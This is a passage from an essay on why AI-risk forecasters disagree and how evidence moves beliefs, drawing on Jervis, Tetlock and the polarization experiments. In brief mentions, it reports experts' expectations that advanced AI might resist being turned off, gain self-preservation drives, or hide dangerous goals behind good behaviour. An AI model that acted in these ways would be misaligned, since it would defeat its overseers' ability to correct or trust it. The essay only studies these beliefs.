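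That claim seems too strong. The safety researchers know these terms from their jobs and were also the most worried, so even a few of them could produce a weak correlation. People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. Most respondents barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

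The survey also included a small experiment in which each participant read one of four short passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterward, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, and the reading took less than five minutes, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The 2023 skeptics had far more time with the arguments and also changed little.

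Field's more useful finding may be that opinions clustered. Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that it would have no goals of its own, that people could always turn it off, and that the risks were overstated. Others saw it as an agent that might resist control. These opinions partly follow from one another, since a machine without goals has no reason to resist being turned off. But the division resembles the one in FRI's study, where many skeptics expected AI to remain a tool.

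### What do people disagree about in public?

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of disagreement in episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which has long interviews with many well-known AI researchers. The revised version covers episodes from 2018 to March 2026. Two language models independently extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, and a third combined the results. The models then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different guest. They classified the conclusions in 7,526 pairs as incompatible.

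For these pairs, the models looked for "root" disagreements, meaning ones that don't depend on any other disagreement. Their shares are more informative next to how often each kind of premise came up at all:

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
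| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions account for the small remainder. Guests talked about current facts more than anything else but disagreed about them relatively little, and they seldom disagreed about values. For example, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes nobody can control superintelligent AI permanently, both treated extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expected AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, and thought that good AI systems would help protect people from bad ones. Yampolskiy argued in a separate episode that there is no second chance after extinction. As in the worked example, they disagreed about whether people can recover from a failure.

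The study also provides a limited test of the skeptics' complaint about long arguments. Across all the AI topics in the interviews, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. If pessimists relied on much longer chains of reasoning, the difference should be bigger. But the count doesn't show whether every premise is essential, and some arguments reach the same conclusion by several independent routes.

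Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation. That is reassuring about the extraction, but language models also did the harder task of deciding which disagreement lies at the root of another. The guests were chosen by one host and were not a sample of experts. Koçak and colleagues note that they analyzed only what people said, which may differ from the reasoning that led to their opinions. For example, a guest who was worried about losing face or funding would be unlikely to give that as a reason.

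### Incentives and group loyalty

Karger and colleagues suspected that tournament participants were trying to confirm their existing views. The tournament also rewarded participants for predicting other people's forecasts, and how well they did provides some evidence about this suspicion. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting what experts would say, but the superforecasters were better at predicting other superforecasters. In both groups, people who predicted others' forecasts well tended to give lower estimates of risk. The experts who scored in the top fifth gave a median estimate of 0.24% for the risk of extinction by AI, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole.

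This could mean that the most worried experts had wrongly assumed others shared their fears. But that top fifth included only five AI experts. Superforecasters are also a small community and often discuss forecasts with one another, which would help them guess each other's answers. And someone who predicts opinions about AI well may still be wrong about AI.

Both camps had personal reasons not to change their minds. Someone who has made a career in AI safety would find it awkward to decide that the danger is tiny, and a superforecaster known for resisting hype might not want to fall for it now. FRI didn't measure these social pressures, but the 2023 participants were paid by the hour, so they had no financial reason to keep disagreeing.

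Participants' loyalty to their own side doesn't explain the results very well by itself. Skeptics who only wanted to defend their side had no reason to give AI a 30% chance of doing severe harm, and six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Members of each camp expected to be influenced if people they trusted changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would more likely take such a change as a sign of important new evidence than simply conform. They don't claim to know why some people rely on theoretical arguments and others on past cases, but suggest that knowledge of AI, professional training, personality and social incentives may all contribute.

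## How do prior beliefs decide what counts as a signal?

The American political scientist Robert Jervis spent much of his career on a similar problem in foreign policy. Officials often read the same reports about another country and reach opposite conclusions about its intentions. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), Jervis argued that officials on both sides fit new information to theories they already hold, and that nobody can make sense of the world in any other way.

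On this view, whether someone treats a report as signal or noise depends on what they think is going on. Jervis compared this to looking at a ball through one eye. A golf ball nearby, a baseball farther away and a basketball farther still can all form the same image on the retina. Without another clue, the viewer can't tell which it is, and even someone with good eyesight can guess wrong. Such cases are rare in vision, but Jervis thought they were common in international relations, where intentions are hard to observe and governments lie about them.

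### How beliefs affect what people notice

Jervis expected theories to have the most influence when the information is ambiguous and when people are very confident in the theory. One reason is that people need less evidence to recognize something they expect than something they don't. (He cited an experiment in which people were slow to identify playing cards with the wrong colors, such as a red spade.)

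Expectations often come from experience. After Germany defeated France in 1871, the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, mainly wanted to keep things as they were, but for at least ten years most European statesmen suspected him of planning more aggression. The evidence was ambiguous because his efforts to keep the peace looked much like his earlier preparations for war. People's jobs can also shape what they expect. Jervis thought that diplomats who watch for threats rarely mistake an aggressor for a peaceful country, but often mistake a peaceful country for an aggressor.

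People also interpret a message in light of what is already on their minds. On November 27, 1941, officials in Washington warned Walter Short, the general commanding the US Army in Hawaii, to expect "hostile action" at any moment. They meant an attack from outside, but Short was mainly worried about sabotage and thought the warning was about that. The officials didn't realize how differently he saw the situation, and wrongly believed he had received decoded Japanese messages pointing to a surprise attack. Japan bombed Pearl Harbor ten days after the warning. Jervis concluded from cases like this that misunderstanding is especially likely when each side assumes the other has the same background information.

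People also settle on an explanation too early. Officials often do so because they have to act before the evidence is complete, but Jervis thought it also happens unconsciously. A little confirmation can fix an idea in someone's mind and make later information harder to absorb.

People may keep a belief despite a conflicting report because they don't notice the conflict, dismiss the report as unimportant, add a small exception to their theory, or doubt the source. In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis observed that people accept a message that makes sense to them whoever it comes from, but usually accept a strange one only from a source they respect.

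These defenses work best when awkward information arrives a little at a time. Someone who gets one puzzling report a month can explain each one away, but might have to rethink their beliefs if a year's worth arrived at once. A review of the 1976 book on The Cove, an Australian Army website, makes the related point that people don't ordinarily examine their basic beliefs until they face shocks and unpleasant choices.

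### One arms build-up, two explanations

Jervis's main example in the 1976 book involves two theories about the causes of war. Suppose a rival country starts building more missiles.

Under the deterrence model, the great danger is that an aggressor will think its opponents are weak. The new missiles suggest that the rival is preparing to attack, or to get its way by threatening to. The best response is to build more missiles and avoid concessions, which an aggressor would take as a sign of weakness.

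Under the spiral model, the main danger is mutual fear. Governments can't be sure of each other's intentions, so each buys weapons in case the other is hostile, which makes each look more hostile to the other. On this view, the rival's new missiles suggest that it is frightened. Building more in response would frighten it further, while reassurance might end the arms race.

Domsalla writes in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, a set of notes on the book, that governments that treat a rival's weapons as a sign of aggression don't usually apply this reasoning to their own weapons. They know they are arming for defense and tend to assume that everyone else knows this too.

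Suppose the government builds more missiles, and the rival responds by building even more. A believer in deterrence and a believer in the spiral model both become more confident in their views. The believer in deterrence concludes that the rival was aggressive all along and that the government should have built more in the first place, while the believer in the spiral model concludes that the government scared the rival, as she had warned.

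If aggressive and frightened countries are equally likely to respond this way, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the response is not evidence for either theory. Jervis thought people often miss this because they notice that a fact fits their own theory and overlook that it fits the other one just as well.

The choice of model has serious consequences because threats often work in situations where concessions would make things worse, and vice versa, as an MIT OpenCourseWare handout on the two models explains. During the Cold War, Western scholars argued about which approach to take with the Soviet Union. Jervis thought they disagreed because they held different beliefs about what the Soviet Union wanted, not because they had different values, methods or general views of international relations. He also complained that the spiral theorists assumed the Soviets were acting out of fear and gave little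 or no evidence for it.

Some events do distinguish between theories. As long as Hitler demanded only areas where ethnic Germans lived, his demands could be explained either by a wish to unite all Germans or by unlimited ambitions. When he took over the rest of Czechoslovakia, where most people weren't German, only the second explanation still fit. This convinced the supporters of appeasement that they had to stop him. Jervis wondered what would have happened if Hitler had made demands on Poland before taking the rest of Czechoslovakia. Both explanations would still have fit, and the British might have gone on misjudging him.

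The German invasion of Norway in 1940 is a similar example. The British and Norwegians had detected German ships heading toward Norway, but they expected the ships to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic. The first part of the route was the same for an invasion as for a breakout, so observers took the ships' course as proof that they had been right, and the invasion surprised them. Jervis thought they should have been a bit less confident in their interpretation, though he didn't think it was foolish.

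### When is it reasonable to fit facts to a theory?

Scientists fit facts to theories all the time. They regularly get results that contradict basic scientific laws, and they usually throw the data out because they know there must be a mistake. They are nearly always right, and science would make little progress if they gave up a successful theory whenever a measurement didn't fit. Jervis drew on the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Michael Polanyi, who defended this stubbornness.

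Prior beliefs occasionally cause someone to miss a discovery. In 1795, the French astronomer Jérôme Lalande noticed that a star had moved relative to the others. Stars don't do this, so he crossed out his first observation, put a question mark next to the second and moved on. He had been looking at Neptune, which nobody identified for another half century. Even so, Jervis thought we shouldn't be too quick to condemn him.

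Jervis therefore separated rational consistency from irrational consistency. Beliefs are rationally consistent if they fit together because the person has good reason to think the world fits together that way. For example, if people in the West believe the Soviet Union is hostile, it is reasonable for them to become suspicious of a politician the Soviets praise, even if their belief about the Soviet Union is wrong. Some psychologists thought this suspicion was irrational.

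Consistency among a person's beliefs is irrational if it comes from pressures they wouldn't accept as legitimate once aware of them, such as the wish to avoid difficult trade-offs. One warning sign is that beliefs with little to do with each other all support the same conclusion.

In the winter of 1939, the Soviet Union demanded a military base from Finland. Finns who thought granting the base would be disastrous also tended to think the Soviets would back down if Finland refused. Those who thought Finland could safely make the concession tended to think the Soviets would fight. But how much the base mattered to Finland was very weak evidence of whether the Soviets were bluffing. Each group had arrived at beliefs that made the decision easy. This doesn't show that either group was wrong, and Jervis thought the Finns who wanted to make concessions were probably right on both points.

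He also criticized people for failing to look for important evidence that was easy to get. In the 1976 book he called this irrational, because deciding intelligently includes searching for information as well as weighing what turns up. He thought people could be too willing to change their minds, but were more often too slow.

Jervis worried less about wishful thinking than about expectations. He thought that when the two conflict, people usually interpret evidence to fit what they expect rather than what they want. In the 1960s, for example, the US government would have liked to believe that North Vietnam was about to negotiate, but it expected the opposite and interpreted ambiguous evidence accordingly.

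People who turn out to be right may not have been more open-minded than people who turn out to be wrong. Winston Churchill saw the danger from Hitler earlier than Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister who tried to appease him. But Jervis thought that Churchill, like Chamberlain, fitted each Nazi action to his own theory instead of weighing it impartially, and that Churchill's theory happened to be correct.

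### Iraq's missing weapons

Jervis (2010) later applied these ideas to the Iraq War in *Why Intelligence Fails*. Before the invasion in 2003, American and British intelligence agencies believed that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding his nuclear program. In fact, he no longer had active programs. Jervis concluded that the fundamental reason for the mistake was that the agencies' view was much more plausible than the alternatives.

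Saddam had used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s and had tried to develop nuclear ones. He still had the money and the technicians, and he obstructed UN inspectors, which seemed pointless if he had nothing to hide. After the 1991 Gulf War, American intelligence agencies had discovered that they had badly underestimated his weapons programs, and they were anxious not to do so again.

Analysts interpreted ambiguous evidence with all this in mind. Iraq had used intermediaries to buy aluminum tubes, and most agencies took the secrecy as a sign that the tubes were for enriching uranium. They were actually for ordinary rockets. UN resolutions prohibited Iraq from importing them for that purpose too, so it would have needed to hide the purchase either way. Analysts also saw special tanker trucks at suspicious sites. Trucks like these had accompanied chemical weapons in the Gulf War, but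 they were also useful for safety around conventional explosives.

Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the UN about intercepted orders to remove all traces of banned weapons from Iraqi bases. The Americans took the orders to mean that Iraq was hiding its weapons, but Iraq could have been trying to show that it had given them up. Jervis points out that if the same orders had come from Canada, analysts would rightly have drawn very different conclusions.

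The dissenters reasoned in much the same way. The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected reports that Iraq was seriously trying to buy uranium from Niger. Its analysts did so because they thought Iraq wouldn't try something with such a high risk of discovery, not because they had read the reports more carefully than anyone else.

Jervis accepts all of this as a normal part of intelligence work. He faults the analysts for not realizing how much their conclusions depended on what they already believed, and for treating those conclusions as new evidence.

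An example with invented numbers shows why this is a mistake. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that Iraq has chemical weapons, which is odds of 4 to 1. She sees a photograph of a tanker truck. The truck would be just as likely to be there if Iraq had only conventional weapons, so her odds should stay the same. But because she already believes Iraq has chemical weapons, she decides the truck is probably carrying them and gives the photograph a likelihood ratio of 3. Her odds rise to 12 to 1, or about 92%. After two more photographs like this, she is 99% sure, even though none of the three was evidence for chemical weapons.

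The agencies also believed Iraq was very good at hiding things, which made their main belief almost impossible to disprove. One CIA memo argued that years of "fruitless searches" for biological weapons facilities showed that they were well hidden. Iraq had deceived inspectors before, so it was reasonable to suspect concealment. But the analysts treated it as a fact and never asked what they would expect to see if there were nothing to find.

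Jervis had found a similar problem in 1979, when he studied the CIA's failure to see that the Shah of Iran might fall. Analysts expected the Shah to use force against any serious threat. Defense Media Network's *Prevailing Beliefs* explains that when he didn't, they inferred that the protesters weren't very powerful. This inference became more misleading as his position worsened without a crackdown.

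Both AI camps have beliefs that can lead them to discount contrary evidence. A skeptic who sees progress in AI as another round of hype has little reason to reconsider when an impressive new system comes out. A concerned forecaster who expects a dangerous AI to hide its goals can discount a long period of good behavior. Neither belief is unreasonable, since there have been many episodes of hype and an AI with dangerous goals might hide them. The danger is that a forecaster will use such a belief to dismiss every inconvenient observation, or will count each dismissal as further support for it.

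Better analysis probably wouldn't have revealed the truth about Iraq, because the truth was so strange. Saddam wanted Iran and his enemies at home to think he still had the weapons, even though this gave the United States a reason to overthrow him. Iraqi scientists wouldn't explain what happened to some missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and were afraid he would find out. Jervis thinks careful analysts should still have concluded that Iraq probably had active weapons programs, but with much less certainty.

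### Would more information help?

In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter gave an influential explanation of why the Japanese attack surprised the United States. American officials had many signs that an attack was coming, but these signals were lost in the noise of irrelevant and misleading reports. This explanation suggests that agencies could avoid surprises by collecting more information, sharing it faster and filtering it better.

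After the attacks of September 11, 2001, people similarly blamed intelligence agencies for failing to "connect the dots". Jervis thinks the phrase is misleading because there are countless dots and many ways to connect them. In hindsight, it seems obvious that someone should have investigated the Arab students at American flying schools who had no clear plans to work as pilots. But Jervis is sure that if the terrorists had attacked with chemical trucks instead, people would have found equally alarming reports about students at truck-driving schools.

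Jervis and Wohlstetter differ partly in emphasis. She also showed that different parts of the US government understood the same Japanese messages differently, and Jervis took the example of General Short from her book. He agreed with her that noise surrounds accurate clues. But if the main problem is that noise hides the signals, a better search should find them. Jervis thought people need the right hypothesis before they can recognize a signal, and more reports may just give them more material that seems to fit the wrong hypothesis.

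In early 2002, the CIA told its agents around the world to look for information about Iraq's weapons. Jervis notes that asking people to look for something makes them more likely to find it, whether or not it is there. The agency collected a lot of new information before the war, and much of it appears to have been wrong. Its major effort to question Iraqi scientists turned up no evidence of active programs, but analysts paid little attention to this result.

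The reports also weren't independent of each other. An Iraqi defector known as "Curveball" claimed to know about mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, but he had invented the story. Some intelligence officers thought the way to check a source like him was to see whether his information fit with everything else. It did, so he seemed reliable, and his reports then made everything else look more convincing.

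Jervis's cases show that the number of reports is a poor guide to how much anyone has learned. More information can still be very useful if it is much more likely under one theory than under another, as the takeover of Czechoslovakia was. It also helps if the information arrives all at once.

### Objections to the psychological explanation

Some critics think Jervis blames the intelligence failure in Iraq too much on psychology and not enough on politics. The political scientist Rovner (2012) blames a "complete collapse" in relations between intelligence agencies and policymakers, and argues that pressure from above distorted the estimates. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, a 2012 blog post, objects that mistaken intelligence can't be blamed for the decision to invade. Neither President Bush nor his national security advisor read the whole estimate at the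 time, and the campaign to win public support had started before it was written.

Jervis agrees with the second point. He thinks Bush would probably have gone to war anyway, and his book tries to explain a mistaken belief, not the invasion. He disputes Rovner's view by pointing out that the intelligence services of countries that opposed the war also believed Iraq had active programs. American agencies also resisted heavy pressure to say that Saddam was working with al-Qaeda. If they had only wanted to please the White House, they would presumably have given in on that too.

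These comparisons make it unlikely that pressure created the basic belief. They are weaker evidence that pressure didn't affect how certain the agencies were. Foreign services weren't fully independent sources, since Curveball was a German informant whose reports reached the Americans through German intelligence. Jervis also concedes that the political atmosphere encouraged too much certainty. He suspects that atmosphere is why the agencies didn't reconsider when UN inspectors returned in late 2002 and found nothing. Expectations and politics both seem to have mattered, at different stages.

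Another objection is that countries can end up in an arms race without misunderstanding each other. In *Three Types of Spirals*, the political scientist Van Evera complains that Jervis never spelled out what a spiral consists of, and that this held back later research. In one of Van Evera's three types, a government builds weapons for its own safety, knowing that they will threaten others, so correcting misperceptions wouldn't end the spiral.

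It is also hard to show that a misperception happened and that it caused anything, a problem *Misperception and the Causes of War* (Levy, 1983) examines in detail. A wrong conclusion isn't enough to show misperception, because careful people can be wrong. Jervis's comparison of Churchill and Chamberlain makes this problem worse for his own theory. If both men fitted the facts to their beliefs in the same way, this habit can't explain why only one of them was wrong about Hitler.

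Jervis acknowledges that studying only failures can't show what causes them, and he suspects that analysts rely on plausibility just as much when they are right. He also considers that he may have found that expectations shaped analysts' judgments about Iran and Iraq because his earlier research had led him to expect it, though he doubts that this is the whole explanation. Historical cases can't isolate the effect of prior beliefs, because the people involved usually had different information as well as different beliefs. In an experiment, researchers can measure people's beliefs first and then give everyone the same evidence.

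## Do people shown the same evidence move further apart?

A well-known Stanford experiment seemed to show that opposing groups move further apart when they read the same mixed evidence. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, argued that this happens because people with strong opinions accept evidence for their own side at face value and look hard for faults in evidence against it.

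### The death penalty experiment

The researchers surveyed 151 undergraduates about the death penalty and picked 48 with strong, consistent views, half of them in favor and half against. Each student read about two studies, one of which found that the death penalty deters murder and one of which found that it doesn't. The researchers had made up both. The students went through the same steps for each study:

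1. They read a card with the main result and rated how much it had changed their views, on a scale from −8 to 8.
2. They read about the study's methods and what critics thought was wrong with it.
3. They rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, and wrote a short explanation.
4. They rated the change in their views again.

One study compared murder rates in neighboring states with and without the death penalty, and the other compared murder rates before and after states adopted it. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so a difference in quality between the methods couldn't explain the ratings.

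The political scientists Guess and Coppock (2020) reprint the average answers in an appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*:

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the study that found no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty | +1.5 | −1.7 |
| Reported change in belief that it deters murder | +1.4 | −1.8 |

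The opponents had a low opinion of both studies, but they judged the one that contradicted their view much more harshly. Both groups said the evidence had made them more certain.

At first, when the students had read only the result card for the study that found no deterrence, supporters and opponents both reported becoming less favorable to the death penalty. The supporters reported moving back toward it after reading the details and criticisms, which gave them reasons to dismiss the result. Edwards and Smith found something similar in two later experiments, reported in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (1996). People spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, thought of more objections to them, and judged them weaker.

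### What the experiment didn't measure

The Stanford researchers relied on students' own reports of how much their opinions had changed. A supporter who has just written an essay defending the death penalty may choose a positive number to show which side she is on, even if her opinion is the same as before. It is safer to ask people for their opinions before and after they see the evidence and compare the answers.

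In four later studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found substantial bias in how people rated evidence. Participants also reported becoming more extreme about capital punishment. But according to Guess and Coppock, none of the retests that compared opinions before and after people saw the evidence found polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that real polarization happens but is uncommon. They also pointed out that some apparent polarization comes from people who had no opinion at first and then formed a moderate one. These findings are compatible if a few individuals become more extreme while the average doesn't.

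The experiment also had no control group. Every student read both studies, so it is impossible to tell what effect either one had by itself, or how the students would have answered without reading them.

In 2014, Guess and Coppock repeated the study online, showing 118 people a slightly updated version of the same mixed evidence. Their results were very similar to the original ones. Supporters rated the quality of the study on their side 3.2 points higher than that of the opposing study, and opponents rated theirs 2.8 points higher. Both groups again reported moving further toward their own side. Comparing people's actual answers before and after gave a different result. Guess and Coppock think the original study is easy to repeat but doesn't show what its authors thought it did.

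### Three larger experiments

The retest was part of a larger project in which Guess and Coppock ran three experiments. They randomly assigned people to different information to measure its effect on those who initially agreed or disagreed with it. They looked for "backlash", which occurs when evidence for a position makes a group less favorable to it. *Errata*, a later list of corrections to the article, lists 1,169 participants in the second experiment and 686 in the third.

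**Gun control.** The first experiment took place in June 2016, soon after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida, with 2,122 participants chosen to represent the US population. Some participants saw graphs from an invented study in which states with stricter gun laws had fewer gun deaths and assaults. Others saw graphs with the opposite pattern, and a control group saw neither. The graphs had little effect on a combined measure of opinions about gun policy. On the simpler question of whether gun laws should be stricter, the graphs against gun control lowered support by about 7 percentage points among people who had been in favor, whereas a backlash would have raised it.

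In the second experiment, most participants watched two videos about the minimum wage, either on the same side or on opposite sides, and then said what the federal minimum, $7.25 an hour at the time, should be. Compared with seeing one video on each side, seeing two in favor of an increase raised the average answer by $1.40 among supporters and $0.60 among opponents. Seeing two against an increase lowered it by $1.70 among supporters and $0.70 among opponents. Opponents moved less than supporters in both directions, and their $0.60 increase might be due to chance, but neither group moved away from the position the videos argued for.

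**The death penalty.** The third experiment used new combinations of the Stanford materials, including studies with inconclusive results. Participants rated their belief that the death penalty reduces crime from 1 to 7. These averages come from Guess and Coppock's statistical model, before adjusting for participants' backgrounds:

| Studies shown | Supporters | Opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
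| Two that found no deterrence | 4.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Two inconclusive | 4.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| One on each side | 5.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Two that found deterrence | 5.4 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

Going from two studies against deterrence to two in favor moved each group by about one point. The groups still disagreed by more than two points whatever they read. Mixed evidence, which the Stanford researchers had expected to drive people apart, left the same gap as inconclusive evidence. (The comparison isn't perfect, because everyone in this experiment read something.)

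People changed their factual beliefs more than their opinions about policy. The same change in evidence moved support for the death penalty by about 0.7 points among supporters but only 0.2 among opponents. This makes sense, since many people who oppose executions would still oppose them even if executions reduced crime.

Across the three experiments, 23 of the 24 estimates for supporters and opponents were in the direction of the evidence, and the exception was tiny. Eleven of the 24 were statistically significant.

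In the minimum wage experiment, opinions varied more among people who saw one particular pair of opposing videos than among people who saw videos unrelated to the debate. This could be due to backlash, or to some people being persuaded more than others. An average shift toward the evidence can also hide individuals who moved away from it.

Other researchers have reported backlash. Guess and Coppock describe a 2010 study by Nyhan and Reifler in which correcting false claims, including one about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, sometimes strengthened the false belief. When Wood and Porter tried the same design 36 times on a range of issues, they found this effect only once. There is better evidence of backlash with vaccines. Correcting a false belief about them made people who were already wary less willing to get vaccinated, and Nyhan and Reifler found this again in a second study. Backlash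 therefore seems real but unusual.

### Biased ratings, polarization and parallel updating

Coppock (2021) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that people who disagree usually respond to information in the same direction and by similar amounts, a pattern called parallel updating. Coppock accepts that the strong form of the claim, that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, is false. The weaker form is that no group moves away from the evidence.

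Biased assimilation is about how people judge evidence, so it can occur with either parallel updating or polarization, which are about how beliefs change. For example, a supporter of the death penalty might think a study against it is badly done and still become slightly less confident that executions deter murder. Someone who saw only her rating of the study would wrongly assume that it had no effect on her.

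Parallel updating has exceptions. Coppock distinguishes arguments and facts from "group cues", which tell people who supports a policy. Learning that Republicans in Congress support a bill tends to make Republican voters like it more and Democratic voters like it less. Opinions can also diverge over decades. Republicans and Democrats had nearly the same average views on abortion in the 1970s and 1980s, but later moved far apart. This may be partly because people changed parties to match their views.

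It can also be hard to say whether two groups moved by the same amount. Between 2001 and 2019, support for same-sex marriage rose by 28 percentage points among Democrats and 16 among Republicans. But Republican support started much lower, so it grew proportionally more, by 76% compared with 65% among Democrats. The AI forecasts raised the same problem, because the gap seemed to close by a different amount in percentage points than in log odds.

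FRI's 2023 study didn't measure biased assimilation directly, because it didn't ask both camps to rate the same piece of evidence. Many skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments about AI, which looks like biased assimilation. But one skeptic, Gus, had distrusted thought experiments since college, so at least his distrust wasn't just a way to dismiss an unwelcome conclusion about AI.

The study measured how forecasts changed and found a mixture of slight convergence, parallel updating and no change, but no polarization between the camps. To polarize, a concerned forecaster would have to raise their forecast while a skeptic lowered theirs. None of the eleven concerned participants raised their forecast, so this didn't happen in any of the 121 possible pairs. In 30 pairs the two people moved toward each other, in 24 both lowered their forecasts, and in the other 67 at least one person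 didn't change their forecast.

The results of the 2022 tournament fit parallel updating better, because the AI experts and the superforecasters both became less worried about extinction by AI but remained far apart.

### Political experts whose forecasts failed

Philip Tetlock found that political experts, too, often resist changing their minds after a failed forecast. He reported this in a 1999 article and in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

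Tetlock used Bayes' rule to judge how far the experts should have moved. Before the outcome was known, they had estimated how likely an event was if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. These two estimates give a likelihood ratio, so the experts had effectively committed themselves to a particular change of mind.

Suppose an expert is 80% confident in her view, which is odds of 4 to 1. She thinks a government has a 20% chance of falling if she is right and an 80% chance if her rival is right. If the government falls, she should multiply her odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 0.2 / 0.8, or 1/4. That makes her odds 1 to 1, so her confidence should fall by 30 percentage points to 50%.

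Tetlock divided experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and are more skeptical of grand theories. According to *Expert Political judgment*, Collins's notes on Tetlock's book, foxes who were surprised moved their beliefs about 59% as far as they should have. In the example, that would leave the expert about 62% confident instead of 50%. Hedgehogs were less willing to change their minds.

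Experts had several ways to explain a failed forecast without giving up the theory behind it. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2014) describes two common ones: claiming that the predicted event almost happened (the "close-call" defense) or that it hasn't happened yet (the "off-on-timing" defense). CXO Advisory, an investment research website, lists blaming bad luck as another in its summary of the 2005 book. Vague language also makes experts hard to prove wrong. *Forecasting tournaments* notes that "might happen" could mean a probability of anywhere from 10% to 90%.

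In a recorded talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) recalled seeing this on both the left and the right in the 1980s. Liberals were sure President Reagan was dangerous, and conservatives were sure the Soviet Union was permanent. Neither side's predictions did well when Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and the Soviet Union later collapsed, but both rationalized their mistakes.

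These defenses are sometimes correct, because events do nearly happen and a sound forecast can be a few years early. But someone who uses the close-call defense after a failure should also admit when a successful forecast almost failed. And if an expert expected an event by a certain date, each year without it should at least slightly lower their confidence in the theory behind the forecast.

The off-on-timing defense is especially easy to use in the debate about AI. A concerned forecaster can say that a predicted danger is still coming, and a skeptic who expected progress to stall can say that it will stall soon. The main forecasts extend to 2100, so neither has to admit being wrong for a long time. Tetlock's method suggests that forecasters could partly remedy this by writing down in advance how much a nearer event should change their minds.

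### Do people with extreme views update less?

The concerned and skeptical camps are at opposite ends of a range of opinion, so it matters whether people with extreme views are more rigid. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether conservatives are more rigid than liberals, the two sides are about equally rigid, or extremists on both sides are the most rigid.

Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) brought supporters of all three theories together for *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*. They listed 44 ways that researchers had measured rigidity, but the only one they could agree was a fair test was how much people change their beliefs when they see evidence. They then ran two studies with 6,181 American participants in total, and preregistered both by recording their plans before collecting the data.

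Participants rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, saw evidence for each one, and rated it again. The researchers wrote the statements in pairs so that neither side had an advantage. For example, one person might see evidence that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents, and another might see evidence that state economies do better under Republican governors. In the first study, the evidence was a sentence attributing the finding to a university. In the second, it looked like a blog post.

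Depending on the topic, 54% to 68% of participants moved toward the evidence and 11% to 25% moved away from it. The rest didn't change their answers. In the first study, liberals moved by an average of 20.4 points and conservatives by 17.7. In the second, liberals moved by an average of 14.7 points and conservatives by 12.8.

Politically more extreme participants updated only very slightly less. Participants one standard deviation more extreme than others, roughly the difference between a typical person and someone more extreme than five-sixths of the population, updated 1.0 to 1.5 points less on average. If the same is true of AI, extreme views explain very little of the camps' failure to converge.

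Up to a quarter of people moved away from the evidence, but this isn't necessarily backlash. Someone who answers the same question twice on a 100-point scale may give slightly different numbers for no particular reason, and the studies had no group that answered twice without seeing evidence. The lack of such a group also means that some of the movement toward the evidence could be due to people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The studies didn't check whether the changes lasted.

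The supporters of the rival theories agreed on the size and direction of the effects, but Bowes and colleagues expected other scholars to interpret them differently. Scholars who think conservatives are more rigid could point to a small difference that appeared in both studies, while those who think liberals and conservatives are equally rigid could point out that it was close to zero.

### Do these results apply to trained forecasters?

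Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public who spent a short time on each topic. The closest thing to a test on professionals is an experiment by Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby. They had people read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul in favor of a flat tax, in which everyone above a certain income pays the same rate. One sample came from an online job site, and the other consisted of 518 policy professionals, such as congressional staff, journalists and lawyers.

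Republican professionals who read the article were 0.52 points more favorable to a flat tax, on a 7-point scale, than Republican professionals who didn't. The difference among Democrats was 0.29 points, which could be due to chance. These effects were about half as large as those in the online sample, and much smaller than the roughly 2.5-point gap between the two parties' professionals. Ten days later, the effects had shrunk to 0.18 and 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from zero. People who know a subject well may have less to learn from one more article about it.

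There is good reason to expect small changes among the AI forecasters too, since they already knew many of the arguments, whereas the people in the experiments were reading studies they had never seen. FRI also chose the forecasters because they disagreed, much as the Stanford researchers chose students with strong views.

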